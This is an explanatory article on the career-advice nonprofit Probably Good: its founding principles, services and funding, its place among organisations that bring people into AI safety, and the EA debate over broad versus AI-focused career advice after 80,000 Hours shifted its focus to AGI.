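# Probably Good's place in AI safety field-building and its reception in effective altruism

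## What Probably Good is and what it means by broad career advice

Probably Good is a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want their work to do good. It publishes guides, runs a job board and offers one-to-one calls. Its advice covers many problems, including global health, animal welfare, climate change and advanced AI. Brothers Omer and Sella Nevo launched it in November 2020.

The organisation comes out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. People in the movement disagree about which cause areas matter most. Cause areas are broad problems a person can work on, such as global health, farmed animal welfare or risks from AI. Much of the disagreement is about how much weight to give people who might live in the far future, and how far to trust estimates that nobody can check.

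AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI from doing catastrophic harm, either through misuse or because a system pursues aims its makers never intended. Many people in EA consider it the top priority, especially those who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Some organisations specialise in AI safety field-building, which uses advice, courses, fellowships, job boards and hiring help to increase the number and quality of people reducing risks from AI. Probably Good does a little of this because AI is one of the causes it covers, but it does not rank AI above other causes for everyone.

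### A gap in the advice

In 2020 the best-known source of career advice in EA was the nonprofit 80,000 Hours. In *Anonymous contributors answer* (2020), a set of criticisms that 80,000 Hours published about itself, one contributor worried that people took its advice "as gospel" because it had little competition within EA. Another criticism was that it gave too little support to people whose main concern is not the long-term future.

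Two months later, 80,000 Hours told other groups where they could help. In *What will 80,000 Hours provide (and not provide)*, Benjamin Todd (2020) explained that it aimed to fill the key skill gaps in the most pressing problems and could not offer every service the community needed. He added that its articles were one of the most common ways people discovered EA, although they were "not the ideal introduction for many types of people". Within days, Vaidehi Agarwalla (2020) posted *What career advice gaps are you trying to fill?* on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, asking who planned to fill which gap. One reply came from Animal Advocacy Careers, a new nonprofit for people who want to work on animal welfare.

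The Nevos had felt for a while that EA needed a more generalist careers organisation, and after reading the 80,000 Hours list they asked its staff how a newcomer could help. Both had helped found Effective Altruism Israel and given career advice there for several years. Omer had co-founded and run a start-up, Neowize; Sella headed Google's flood forecasting work and taught applied ethics at Tel Aviv University. In Probably Good's launch post they presented the project as a complement to 80,000 Hours, to which they would send anyone who suited its priorities better. They chose the name partly to keep expectations down. Omer had found that if he did not tell people in the first few minutes of a call how uncertain the advice was, it was very hard to correct the impression half an hour later.

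### The founding principles

The founders called their first principle "optimizing for impact" and applied it to their own management as well as their advice. They meant that an adviser should never be content that a career does some good, and should keep asking which option does the most.

Their second principle was agnosticism. People who are all trying to do as much good as possible can still disagree about morals and evidence, and the Nevos wanted to err on the side of including them. Their example was the split between people who trust only measurable programmes and those who back unlikely bets with a huge possible payoff. They argued that this split is close to the centre of the dispute between global poverty work and work on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential). Where an unsettled question affects a recommendation, they promised to point out which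 assumptions make the path look promising. In a profile of careers in development economics, for instance, they would warn readers that the case for the path is mainly near-term and that its long-term value is unclear. They were not agnostic about well-established empirical findings or views on which the relevant profession agrees.

The third principle was experimentation. The Nevos did not know whether the project would work, and they committed to measuring it and dropping what failed. The breadth was partly a trial to find out which causes had the most unmet demand. They might then specialise, or become a "router" that helps people with early decisions and then passes them to experts. For written advice, they required interviews with at least seven experts in a field before publishing high-confidence advice, and at least three for articles with a low-confidence warning.

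### Three routes to impact

Probably Good's founding document on impact describes three ways the project might do good. The most direct was to help people whom nobody served. The founders, the Nevos, said that 80,000 Hours served people with long-term concerns fairly well and that Animal Advocacy Careers had begun to serve its own field. People drawn to global health, climate change, mental health or scientific research found little career guidance, they said, and most of it was shallow. They also had in mind people at other career stages and people who would struggle to enter the paths that existing advisers favoured.

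The founders also thought Probably Good could help build the EA community. More than half of respondents to the 2018 EA Survey had named 80,000 Hours as an important factor in getting them involved, so career advice was clearly a way into the movement. In the founders' view, an organisation that openly accepted different values might attract people who disagreed with common EA views and give them time to reconsider.

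The last route was "a step on the way to priority paths". Some people might suit the highest-priority work eventually but not yet, for example because they were unwilling to move abroad or were attached to a particular cause. An easier first change could lead to a bigger one later. The founders pointed out that most local EA groups already worked in this open way.

This third route is in slight tension with agnosticism, because an adviser who talks of "top priority paths" has already accepted somebody's ranking. The founders argued that the project should make sense even to a person who cares only about the careers 80,000 Hours recommends, since they hoped it would eventually send more people into those careers. That is a reasonable argument for such a person to support Probably Good, but it does not establish what the organisation itself believes about the ranking. The Nevos listed "How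 do we define and maintain a consistent agnostic worldview?" among their open questions.

### Impartial, broad, accepting

People often confuse three ideas when they discuss this kind of advice. Cause impartiality means choosing a cause only by how much good a person could do by working on it. Broad advice covers several causes and leaves the choice among them largely to the person advised. An adviser who accepts whatever cause a person brings treats that cause as settled from the start and helps the person do well within it.

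The confusion is made worse by the use of "cause neutrality" in two senses. In 2020 the Nevos wrote of people who "don't fully accept cause neutrality", meaning people who were not yet willing to choose a cause by its impact alone. Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker close to the movement, described 13 of its 28 careers grants in 2026 as "cause-neutral", meaning that those programmes helped people into work across several of its priority areas. A programme can easily be cause-neutral in Coefficient Giving's sense even if most of the people it advises are unwilling to choose a cause by impact alone.

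Suppose an engineer seeking career advice has already decided to work on climate change. A strictly impartial adviser would treat that decision as open, ask whether she could do more good elsewhere, and tell her if she could. A broad adviser would offer useful advice on climate change and also on global health or AI, and leave her to weigh them. A purely accepting adviser would not question her choice and would go straight to recommending the best climate jobs.

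The founders had almost exactly this person in mind, since they used climate change as their own example of a "high impact" cause someone might be attached to. In the comments on Probably Good's launch post, someone asked how far they would accept a preferred cause and how far they would try to educate people about the alternatives. One of the founders answered that it depended on the case. They would strongly recommend that someone with no cause in mind read about how to compare causes. They would challenge someone more if her cause did not seem plausibly compatible with EA, but she would not have to agree with them to get help. For causes with a real following within EA, the recommended process for choosing a career would include the hard questions, such as whether animals and future people deserve moral concern, but a reader could skip the whole process and go directly to the careers she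 wanted.

Climate change passed the founders' working test, which was whether a "non-negligible portion" of people in EA thought a cause promising, and they had put it on their own list of potentially effective causes. So the engineer could have had her climate advice, along with a pointer to the arguments for other causes that she was free to ignore. However, while Omer Nevo was happy to help someone who was thinking carefully but had not yet got past some bias, he was not happy to help someone who reached conclusions in "shoddy ways". The founders also expected far more requests for calls than they could meet, in which case they might favour applicants who were open to every way of increasing their impact. An engineer who would discuss only climate could therefore have read the website freely but waited a long time for a call.

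Probably Good is therefore broad, and accepting up to a point. It is also arguably impartial, because its founders defended breadth on grounds of impact. Given moral uncertainty, they thought it plausible that work in all these causes is extremely important.

An AI-focused organisation can also claim to be impartial. If its staff compare causes on equal terms and conclude that an extra person does far more good in AI safety than anywhere else, impartiality gives them a reason to concentrate on AI. They would be partial only if they favoured AI for some other reason, such as finding it more interesting, or refused to look at evidence that might change their conclusion.

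Two impartial advisers can agree on the ranking and still advise the engineer differently if they disagree about how likely she is to follow each suggestion. Suppose, using invented figures, that her present job does 1 unit of good a year, a better climate job would do 3, and a job in AI safety would do 10. Moving to the climate job would gain 2 units a year, and moving to AI safety would gain 9. If advice would give her a 40 per cent chance of moving to the climate job or a 5 per cent chance of moving to AI safety, the expected gains are 0.8 and 0.45, so an adviser who cares only about total good should talk to her about climate. If the chance of a move to AI safety were 15 per cent, the expected gain would be 1.35, and the same adviser should talk to her about AI safety. The founders made this point without numbers, saying that many people have education, experience and skills that make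 a jump to a completely different cause less likely, and sometimes less desirable.

### What it offers now

The written material, the oldest part of the service, consists of a career guide, career profiles and overviews of cause areas. According to BetterEvaluation, a resource site on evaluation, the guide answers three questions, beginning with what it means to make an impact, and it introduces the comparison of causes in that first part. A reader interested in climate change who starts at the beginning will therefore see the case for considering other causes, but one who goes straight to the job board and filters it by cause may never see it.

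The cause overviews now include AI. In May 2026, Probably Good (2026) introduced an article on the subject in *Probably Good's Quick takes*, saying that AI matching or exceeding human intelligence "could very plausibly arrive within the next decade". The article, which draws on research by the organisation Forethought, covers issues beyond AI safety in the usual sense and suggests ways to work on them: dangerous new technologies arriving too fast, the entrenchment of power and the possible welfare of AI systems. Three months earlier, the staff had published a similar introduction to farmed animal welfare.

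The job board started in May 2024 and listed more than 1,600 roles two years later. Users can filter the roles and set up email alerts. Probably Good has also run a newsletter since January 2024.

One-to-one advising has had a less steady history. The founders planned a small number of calls from the start, but the formal service launched only in 2023, as announced in *Probably Good launches improved website & 1-on-1 advising* (Probably Good, 2023). The team initially accepted a wide range of people, partly to learn whether it should specialise. It later stopped the programme, rebuilt it almost from scratch and reopened it in April 2025. Probably Good invited people at all career stages to apply, and a reader who asked whether to apply there or to 80,000 Hours was told to apply to both. *Scaling our one-on-one career advising* (Probably Good, 2025) reported that capacity had roughly doubled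 by November.

In *We grew ~10x last year, and are now planning for the next*, Probably Good (2026) explained that it had paused its group workshops and headhunting (finding candidates for employers) to concentrate on advising. Its advisers had spent a small share of their time on both, and staff think more ambitious versions are probably worth trying. Asked in the comments how the organisation differs from others, they mainly cited its breadth, saying it covers more causes, helps more kinds of people and offers more kinds of service. An adviser may still refer someone to a specialist organisation after a broad first conversation.

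### Leadership and money

Probably Good's founders, Omer and Sella Nevo, no longer run it. In April 2024 it advertised for a chief executive or executive director, and admitted that a shortage of management capacity had held back its work. It chose Itamar Shatz, who has a Cambridge doctorate, had written popular articles on psychology and philosophy, and had joined as head of growth by May 2023. The founders moved to a newly created board.

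Most of Probably Good's publicly recorded funding comes from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. It first granted $300,000 in February 2022, which Probably Good expected to last 18 months and to spend mostly on hiring. The EA Forum's *Probably Good* entry also lists $300,000 as the total from this funder by July 2022. Open Philanthropy granted another $455,800 in February 2023 and $250,000 for online content in May 2024.

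A few months later, the organisation received the grant that changed its size. Open Philanthropy's *Probably Good — General Support (2024)* (2024) lists it as $2,000,000 over two years for general support, and Good Ventures' *Probably Good — General Support (2024)* (2024) dates it to September 2024. It makes up about two-thirds of the roughly $3 million in the four awards.

Open Philanthropy lists none of the four grants under AI risk. It lists the first under "Other Areas" and the rest under "Effective Giving & Careers", a programme that began in 2022. The funder, Coefficient Giving, described Probably Good in *How Three Grantees Are Helping People Find High-Impact Careers* (2026) as serving mainly students and people early in their careers. It added that 80,000 Hours' recent turn to AI safety had made Probably Good "an increasingly valuable resource" for young professionals interested in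 global health and animal welfare.

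## Where Probably Good stands among organisations that bring people into AI safety

The number of people working full time on reducing catastrophic risks from advanced AI grew from a few dozen in 2017 to more than a thousand by 2025. 80,000 Hours' career profile *AI safety fieldbuilding* attributes much of this growth to people who deliberately recruited and trained others. Many of these recruiters and trainers worked in small organisations that each help with only part of the route into the field.

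The route into AI safety has roughly five steps: hearing about the problem, choosing it over other causes, learning the field, gaining supervised experience and finding a job. People often take them out of order, and some skip a few. Probably Good mainly helps people choose a cause and find a job.

### Who helps at each step

People often first come across AI safety through a podcast, a video or a student group, and 80,000 Hours puts a lot of effort into reaching them this way. According to its *Half-year update* for late 2025, 17 of its 50 staff worked on the podcast, videos and website, and another 12 worked in career services, which covers advising, the job board and headhunting. One of its videos, about an incident with the chatbot Grok, had passed three million views. Probably Good works on a much smaller scale, with about 13,000 newsletter subscribers and 9,000 LinkedIn followers according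 to *We grew ~10x last year* (Probably Good, 2026).

People who are still choosing a cause need to compare AI with global health or animal welfare before anyone teaches them about AI in depth. National and city EA groups do much of the work of helping them, and so does Probably Good. When it launched its job board in May 2024, Probably Good said that most of its audience found it without already knowing 80,000 Hours or Animal Advocacy Careers, but gave no figure. If this is still true, many of its readers have not yet come across the argument for AI safety in any detail.

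BlueDot Impact, which runs the AI Safety Fundamentals courses, is probably the best-known provider for people learning about AI safety. In a guide to technical careers in AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend), Charlie Rogers-Smith recommends BlueDot's alignment course to readers who do not know the basic arguments. 80,000 Hours says BlueDot has reached more than 7,000 people since 2021 and has a team of seven.

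Fellowships provide most of the supervised experience. MATS trains researchers, GovAI works on governance, and the Tarbell Fellowship trains journalists and pays them a stipend while they work in newsrooms. Kairos and Constellation, two field-building organisations, estimated that about 2,000 people would train as AI safety research fellows in 2026, compared with about 300 in other kinds of fellowship. Probably Good contributes modestly to this step. In April 2025, it published a list of internships across causes, with a guide to getting one.

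The last step, finding a job, is crowded. 80,000 Hours and Probably Good both run large job boards, and people clicked on roles on Probably Good's board more than 150,000 times in a year. Among 45 organisations that gave 80,000 Hours usable answers, applicants from its board made up about a fifth of the top candidates. 80,000 Hours also headhunts, and in the last quarter of 2025 it produced 647 "strong new leads", meaning people a hiring manager contacted and had not previously known about. Probably Good had headhunted for 11 roles, referring more than 240 candidates, before it paused the work.

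Someone who decides to work on AI safety during a call with Probably Good will usually have to learn and practise the subject elsewhere, and may return later to use its job board.

### Audience and size

In 2025, career advisers at an EA conference in London drew up an overview of their field, which Hautala and JDBauman (2025) edited and published that September as *EA Career Advising Ecosystem Mapping*. The table below uses its descriptions and numbers, except for BlueDot's figure, which comes from 80,000 Hours.

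| Organisation | Main audience | Causes | Form of help | People reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably Good | Advanced students, early- and mid-career professionals | Many | Usually one call with follow-ups, plus guides and a job board | About 500 a year, marked uncertain |
| 80,000 Hours | Recent graduates and experienced professionals | Mainly AI, with some work on pandemics, animal welfare and other problems | Usually one call, plus introductions, media, a job board and headhunting | 1,400–1,600 a year |
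| BlueDot Impact | People learning about AI safety | Mainly AI | Courses, with help finding work | More than 7,000 since 2021 |
| Successif | Professionals with at least 5 years' experience, typically 10 or more | AI safety, both technical and policy | Several sessions over the whole career change | 300–400 a year |
| High Impact Professionals | Mid-career and senior professionals | Any high-impact cause | A six-week group course and a directory of candidates | About 120 in 2024, with 210 projected for 2025 |

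These are rough estimates, and they do not all measure the same thing. Someone who has one call with 80,000 Hours counts as one advisee, and so does someone Successif coaches for months through applications and a job change. Measured by hours of contact, Successif may be much closer to the larger organisations than it appears in the table.

Probably Good's annual figure was presumably a projection, since it appeared only five months after the advising programme reopened. By May 2026, a little over a year after reopening, Probably Good had held more than 500 calls, or about 40 a month. If most people had a single call, the projection was about right. The current rate is probably higher, since capacity doubled during that year.

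80,000 Hours, by contrast, may be holding fewer calls. Its four advisers aimed to hold about 300 in the first quarter of 2026, or 1,200 a year at that rate. That is below the range in the table, although one quarter's target is weak evidence and a fifth adviser had already agreed to join. On these figures, 80,000 Hours still holds more than twice as many calls as Probably Good, compared with three times as many in the 2025 estimates.

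Probably Good's audience overlaps very little with Successif's. Successif works only with experienced people who are interested in AI, while Probably Good takes applicants at any career stage and with almost any background. In *AMA*, a public question session with career advisers on the EA Forum in July 2025, someone asked what people without a degree could do, since so much of the advice seemed to assume one. A respondent pointed them to a filter on Probably Good's job board for roles with no formal education requirement.

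In practice, an organisation's scope is less rigid than a table suggests. In the same session, a software engineer with ten years' experience, who found constant socialising exhausting, asked whether any meaningful job would suit him. Moneer, an adviser from Successif, suggested technical AI safety research and the technical side of AI governance, but also data analysis for global health groups and back-end systems for charities. He added that staying in a well-paid job and donating would be "absolutely legitimate".

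High Impact Professionals is closer to Probably Good in scope, since both cover many causes. It differs mostly in that its participants are further into their careers and work through the material in groups. Employers can also search its directory for candidates, which can help participants with a job hunt after the course ends.

### What Probably Good publishes on AI

Probably Good's main recent piece on AI is its May 2026 article on the wider challenges of advanced AI. One challenge it covers is that relying on AI for information could change how people and institutions form their beliefs. The article also lists relevant organisations.

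Its explanation of fast technological change compares each new technology to a ball drawn from an urn. Most are helpful, like vaccines, but a few are very dangerous, and nobody can be sure which kind a ball is until it is drawn. At the usual pace, society has some time to examine each one. If AI greatly speeds up science, it is as though someone tipped the urn over, and there may be no time to prepare for one dangerous technology before the next arrives. This danger exists even if AI systems do what they are told.

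Forethought, whose research the article draws on, studies neglected questions in AI strategy. Its staff think most work so far has concentrated on misalignment, or AI pursuing unintended aims. They consider that work important, but also study how to govern new weapons and automated armies, what rights digital beings should have and how to prevent dictatorship. Drawing on Forethought fits Probably Good's habit of looking for gaps, since someone who wants to learn about misalignment already has BlueDot's courses and a great deal of material from 80,000 Hours.

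Probably Good did not rank these problems against other causes when it announced the article. In February 2026 it had called farmed animal welfare "one of the most important cause areas out there", which is at least as strong as anything it said about AI in May. By contrast, 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* puts risks from advanced AI at the top. 80,000 Hours therefore gives a clearer answer, right or wrong, to readers who want to be told which problem matters most.

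Some of Probably Good's general guides may also be useful to AI safety. It published a guide to operations careers in July 2025 and an introduction to policy careers that December, and AI safety organisations need people with both backgrounds. For example, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy received thousands of applications for one round of its policy fellowship, but only a few from qualified people when it tried to hire someone to help run the fellowship. A good operations manager who came to Probably Good with no particular cause in mind might suit such a role. However, 80,000 Hours regards dedication to reducing AI risk as critical in field-building, so general competence would probably not be enough.

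### How people move between organisations

Probably Good has not become purely the "router" that its founders considered in 2020, but it now has some of the connections to specialists. When advising reopened in 2025, a student organiser at the University of Chicago asked whether Probably Good could advise everyone who finished the group's introductory course, around 13 people a quarter. Probably Good agreed, at least for the time being. By November, it was also inviting fellowships, bootcamps and courses to set up arrangements with its advisers.

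A student might go from a university group to a Probably Good adviser, and from there to BlueDot or Successif. It is hard to tell how often this happens, because Probably Good's May 2026 figures include the candidates it passed to employers through headhunting but not the advisees it referred to specialist organisations. Probably Good could plausibly work as a router between these organisations, but without that number its actual importance for AI safety is unclear.

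People also find Probably Good through AI safety resources. *Advisors*, a directory of free guidance calls for people who want to contribute to AI safety, had 19 active entries in March 2026, including Probably Good, 80,000 Hours, Successif and High Impact Professionals. Probably Good's entry describes help with brainstorming career paths, comparing options and planning next steps, and does not mention AI. Someone who finds Probably Good this way may already have chosen a cause and want only help with a plan. According to the directory, 80,000 Hours does not accept every applicant, so newcomers benefit from having other places to apply.

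The organisations cooperate even though their services overlap. 80,000 Hours advised Probably Good on the design of its new advising programme. Since spring 2025, staff from both have taken part in a working group of career advisers, which had met three times by September. Hautala and JDBauman explained that its organisers had noticed little collaboration among the groups, even though together they gave thousands of advising sessions a year.

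Probably Good's decisions about which jobs to list also affect people who never visit its website, because the listings appear elsewhere. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Career Advising* page credits 80,000 Hours and Probably Good as the source of most of the board's opportunities. Probably Good said it was working on this with the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations, and that other groups had asked to use its listings.

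### Why the job board is so broad

Probably Good highlights some roles on its job board because it is more confident in their impact. Users can filter the board to see only those, but it lists many others. In October 2025, Probably Good announced in *We’re scaling our job board to help people find impactful roles* that the board had tripled to more than 800 roles, with a focus on causes, regions and organisations that get too little attention in EA. The number had doubled by May 2026. In *Launching a massively improved version of our job board*, Probably Good (2026) explained that it had outgrown its old software and had to rebuild the board before adding many more roles.

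When asked why anyone should look beyond the highlighted roles, staff gave three reasons: fit, absorbency and counterfactual impact. Fit is how well a person suits a job, and a reader may be much better at a role that isn't highlighted. Absorbency is how many more people a line of work can take. If every reader applied for the same few jobs, most wouldn't get one. Counterfactual impact is the difference a person makes compared with what would have happened without them. Taking a sought-after job may achieve little if the next candidate would have done it almost as well.

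The strength of this argument depends on the candidate. According to 80,000 Hours, some AI safety jobs attract hundreds of applicants but only a few with what the employer needs, and the best candidate is often much better than the runner-up. Someone who might be the best candidate should apply for those jobs. A longer list gives other candidates more chances to find useful work, as long as they remember that Probably Good is less sure about the roles it has not highlighted.

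### Three invented careers

Suppose three people, all invented, want help.

Lena is in her final year of a biology degree. A student group has introduced her to AI safety, but she is equally worried about factory farming and doesn't know which to work on. Probably Good is a good place to start because an adviser can take both interests seriously. If she leans towards AI, a BlueDot course would let her test her interest with fairly little commitment, and a fellowship could then give her supervised experience. Probably Good can refer her to Animal Advocacy Careers if she prefers to work on animal welfare. Both large job boards would be useful to her in either case.

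Tomas has been a software engineer for nine years and is already convinced he should work on AI safety. He could spend months on courses he does not need. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* says strong software engineers could apply for some research roles immediately, even without a background in machine learning. He should probably send a few applications now and ask 80,000 Hours or Successif for advice at the same time. Probably Good's job board might list an opening he had missed, but he does not need the organisation's help with choosing a cause.

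Ruth has spent twenty years in the British civil service and wants to move into AI policy. She understands government but knows little about AI, so a course makes sense. She may not need a fellowship, since she already has the professional experience that many fellows want. Successif takes people at her level and would support her throughout the career change. If she would rather stay in government, *Advisors* also lists Impactful Government Careers, which helps people find high-impact government roles in the UK. If she were less certain about AI, the group course at High Impact Professionals would let her compare causes alongside people of similar seniority. Probably Good would also accept her application, but it would be most useful if she wanted to discuss her choice of cause one to one.

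## The argument between broad and AI-focused advice

People were arguing about broad career advice before Probably Good had published any. When the founders introduced the organization on the EA Forum in November 2020, they asked for criticism and received a lot of it.

### Objections at the launch

The most popular objection was to the name. A commenter, Michael, thought it sounded "like shrugging and settling for something decent", and another reader would have felt embarrassed to refer anyone to an organisation with that name. Someone else thought from the post's title that it was a review of another project, so the founders reworded the title. Omer Nevo replied that they had tried the name on a range of people, including some who knew nothing about EA, and it had done better than the alternatives. He accepted that it might put some readers off, but he was more worried about people following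 advice with too little thought, and the founders kept the name.

Manuel, who had helped about 30 people plan their careers, raised a more serious problem. He argued that high-impact careers are complicated and change often, so an organisation that tried to cover every cause in every country might advise badly on all of them. He suggested starting with one place, cause or field and expanding later. Sella Nevo answered that he and Omer had already spent several years advising people in Israel, and that they would rely on experts for career-specific advice. He added that they meant to teach readers to investigate their own options instead of giving them final answers. This only partly answers Manuel's objection, because although a method for comparing jobs works in any country, someone choosing between two malaria charities still needs to talk to a person who knows them.

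Another commenter worried about the effect on EA itself. If most people at an EA event had picked their cause more or less by chance and did not want to reconsider, they might still be dedicated and do useful work, but the community would lose some of its habit of comparing causes, which is part of its reason to exist. Omer replied that Probably Good would cover about the same range of causes as EA conferences and charity evaluators already did. He added that they would not advertise or try to grow for several months, so any harm would be small. The first reply still holds up fairly well, since Probably Good's career guide explains how to compare causes near the start. The second no longer applies, now that the organization has held hundreds of calls and runs a large job board.

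### 80,000 Hours turns to AGI

In March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would put its new effort into helping the arrival of AGI go well (80,000 Hours and Bowerman, 2025, *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*). It had ranked AI as the top problem since 2016. Its staff now thought AGI by 2030 was plausible, and they wanted to act before laws and norms were in place.

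80,000 Hours would stop writing new articles unrelated to AGI, and it expected about 80 per cent of podcast episodes to be about AI, up from about 40 per cent over the previous two years. The job board would keep listing other roles but set a higher bar for them. Advising would change least, because the advisers already favoured people interested in AI.

80,000 Hours admitted that other causes would become more neglected, and said it was glad that Animal Advocacy Careers and Probably Good existed. Conor Barnes, who manages its job board, said the three organisations' boards roughly divided the work, with his concentrating on existential risk, Probably Good's on global health and Animal Advocacy Careers' on animals. In a later comment, he recommended the 80,000 Hours board to job seekers who wanted to plan around transformative AI in the coming years.

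Noah Birnbaum's group at the University of Chicago had been encouraging everyone who finished its introductory course to apply to 80,000 Hours for advice. He and the other organisers were already uneasy about presenting it as a source of advice on all EA careers, and he now expected to stop. He asked where else organisers could send people. One reply suggested 80,000 Hours for AI, Animal Advocacy Careers for animal welfare and Probably Good "more generally". Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, also thought Probably Good seemed "a natural home" for much of the broad work, and noted that it had just announced it was restarting its advising. Birnbaum also supports efforts to bring people into AI safety. In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (2026), he mentions helping to run a residency for generalists who want to enter the field.

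Jason, another commenter, thought Probably Good was now "probably the most appropriate choice" for broad advice. He reasoned that the EA Forum and university groups are close to natural monopolies, so the people who run them have a duty to share them among causes. He thought career advice was different because other organisations can offer it too. Chris Leong, who was "extremely glad" about the change, had previously been reluctant to recommend Probably Good, but found its website much better when he looked again. This was one person's quick impression, though as an AI safety advocate he had no particular reason to flatter a broad organisation.

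Rockwell was less hopeful, in a comment that drew more votes than any other in the thread. She wanted 80,000 Hours to keep its broad service and launch the AI work under a separate name. The broad service had been refined over thirteen years, ranked high in search results and had the community's trust, and she did not think newer, smaller projects could match that in the short term. She seems to have been right about reach and a little too pessimistic about advising, as Probably Good has since expanded its advising and job board but still has a far smaller audience than 80,000 Hours.

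### The case for focusing on AI

Supporters of AI-focused advice argue that careers differ enormously in how much good they do, largely because they address different causes. They also argue that AI is the most urgent cause and that advice can move people into it. They conclude that advisers, who have limited time, should spend it where a successful career move does the most good.

Arden Koehler, who runs the 80,000 Hours website, relied on the first of these premises. She conceded that the change might shrink the site's audience, but thought it could still have more impact overall because careers differ so much in impact, "in part based on what causes people focus on". The argument depends heavily on how much they differ. In the earlier example with invented figures, the engineer would do 2 more units of good a year in a better climate job and 9 more in AI safety, so an adviser should talk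 to her about climate only if she is more than 4.5 times as likely to take that advice. If the AI job did 100 units of good instead of 10, she would have to be about 50 times as likely. Someone who believes the gap is that large can reasonably accept losing most of the audience.

Whether the gap is that large depends partly on values. A commenter called zdgroff, who works on AI full time, doubted that existential risk takes priority over other causes without longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most. He thought the case for it might even require a "fanatical" form of that view, in which a tiny chance of an enormous benefit outweighs everything else. Koehler replied that the risks from AI are high enough to make fanaticism unnecessary, though a person might have to care somewhat about future beings. Michael Dickens, another commenter, thought work on factory farming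 looked much more cost-effective in the near term. The first premise is therefore much stronger for people who give the future a lot of weight than for others.

80,000 Hours called AGI by 2030 plausible but "far from guaranteed", citing the speed of recent progress and a forecast from the prediction site Metaculus. Internally, it defined AGI as a system that performs as well as at least half of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. David Mathers, a commenter, objected that an AI could meet the forecast's criteria without doing any task that lasts days or weeks. Niel Bowerman, who co-wrote the announcement, agreed that the forecast was a mediocre proxy and said he had included it mainly to show how far expectations had moved. AI has advanced quickly since March 2025, so AGI by 2030 looks more plausible in late 2026 than it did then, though it is still not certain.

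Even if AI is the most urgent problem, the next person may do more good elsewhere. Ajeya bets in *Ajeya's quick takes* that a number of generalists should probably switch from AI safety and policy to biosecurity. Geoffrey Miller, commenting on the 80,000 Hours announcement, saw no credible way to make AGI go well and thought 80,000 Hours had done harm by encouraging people to join AI companies. Koehler was less pessimistic about the outcome, but said that working out how to pause AI development would fall within the new focus.

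The shortage of staff time is the least controversial premise, but it affects some services more than others. 80,000 Hours explained in *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that writing articles on other subjects would mean writing fewer on AGI, but that listing other jobs barely reduced its search for AGI jobs. The premise therefore supports stopping the articles better than it supports cutting back the job board, though Barnes pointed out that his team spent time finding new roles and checking borderline ones.

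Jakob Lohmar, a commenter, accepted that time was short but still thought 80,000 Hours had made the wrong choice. He argued that EA should have at least one organisation that advises across causes, and that 80,000 Hours was the obvious candidate because of its experience and reputation. Jason countered that EA also needed a very good adviser on AI careers, and that 80,000 Hours could become one faster than anybody else. He asked which of the two gaps another organisation would find easier to fill.

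Probably Good already gave broad career advice and wanted to grow, which supports 80,000 Hours' decision to focus on AI. This argument is not conclusive, because BlueDot and Successif were likewise already working on AI.

### Are there too many applicants?

Advice can make people want a job in AI safety without getting them one. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applications to the MATS research programme rose about twentyfold in three years, and that admission is nearly as competitive as Harvard's. *Stop applying and get to work*, whose author spent about seven months mainly applying for jobs and fellowships, advises people in the same position to start doing the work themselves if they can afford to.

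In *Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated*, MacKinlay (2025) tried to work out when such a career change is worth attempting. His example is Alice, a software engineer in her mid-thirties who gives about a tenth of her income to charity and has saved enough for a six-month job search. To decide, she multiplies the number of applications she could make in a year by the chance that each succeeds, and then by the long-run value of getting a job. If the result is more than a year out of work would cost her, the search is worthwhile.

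Suppose, using simpler figures than MacKinlay's, that Alice could make 24 applications a year, a job would be worth $500,000 to her, including the good she would do in it, and a year without work would cost her $120,000. She breaks even if each application has a 1 per cent chance of success, since 120,000 ÷ (24 × 500,000) = 0.01. At those odds, she has about an 11 per cent chance of an offer within six months. Someone who values the job highly can therefore sensibly start a search that will probably fail.

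The calculation changes when Alice considers who would have got the job without her. If applicants' abilities do not vary enormously, the runner-up is nearly as good as she is, and in MacKinlay's example the good she adds does not make up for her lower pay and lost donations. But the attempt can be worth a lot if a few people are vastly better than everyone else, because beating many other applicants suggests she may be one of them. Nobody has measured which assumption is closer to the truth.

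Far too many people may apply, even if a few of them are exceptional. In one of MacKinlay's scenarios, the field does best with about 11,600 applicants, but individuals have reason to keep joining until there are more than 178,000. Another application costs an applicant only about $690, whereas the field loses out once an extra applicant adds less than $18,000 of good a year. These figures come from invented inputs, so the direction of the result matters more than its size.

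MacKinlay's warning applies mainly to people in mid-career, who give up more when they leave a job, and less to the students and recent graduates who make up much of Probably Good's audience. He also thinks other high-impact careers probably have the same problem, so his model is not in itself an argument for broad advice. It is a reason for all advisers to give people realistic odds and encourage them to apply for a few roles before resigning. Broad advisers do have one practical advantage, because they can readily suggest another field to someone whose applications fail.

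### The case for breadth

Supporters of broad advice say that many people will not or should not switch causes. They also point out that reasonable people disagree about values and evidence, and they expect broad advice to lead some people to AI later.

80,000 Hours accepts part of this, since it does not think everyone should work on AI. One commenter, huw, agreed that AI safety was probably a good idea but had decided against working on it, partly because he was sure it would "totally fry my nerves". Rockwell pointed out that if AGI is five years away, the world needs specialists in nuclear risk and pandemics to do their best work now, whatever they think about AI. This argument is convincing for people with years of experience in another field but weaker for students who have not specialised, and Probably Good advises a lot of students.

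On people who will not switch causes, zdgroff cited an EA Survey finding that about 30 per cent of people in EA would not have got involved if it had not focused on their top cause. The survey question was about the movement, not career advice, but the figure suggests that a single-cause adviser would lose a sizeable audience. Koehler agreed that 80,000 Hours would miss some people, but hoped to attract others, including older people and those who respond to urgency.

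The exchange over longtermism shows a real disagreement about values, but this does not mean that every organisation must be broad. Larks, a commenter who supported the change, noted that 80,000 Hours had never covered opera or beach clean-ups. In his view, neutrality means being willing to back whichever cause the evidence favours. Probably Good also leaves out causes that hardly anyone in EA finds promising. The disagreement is a better argument for having several advisers with different outlooks, so that a person who rejects one can go to another.

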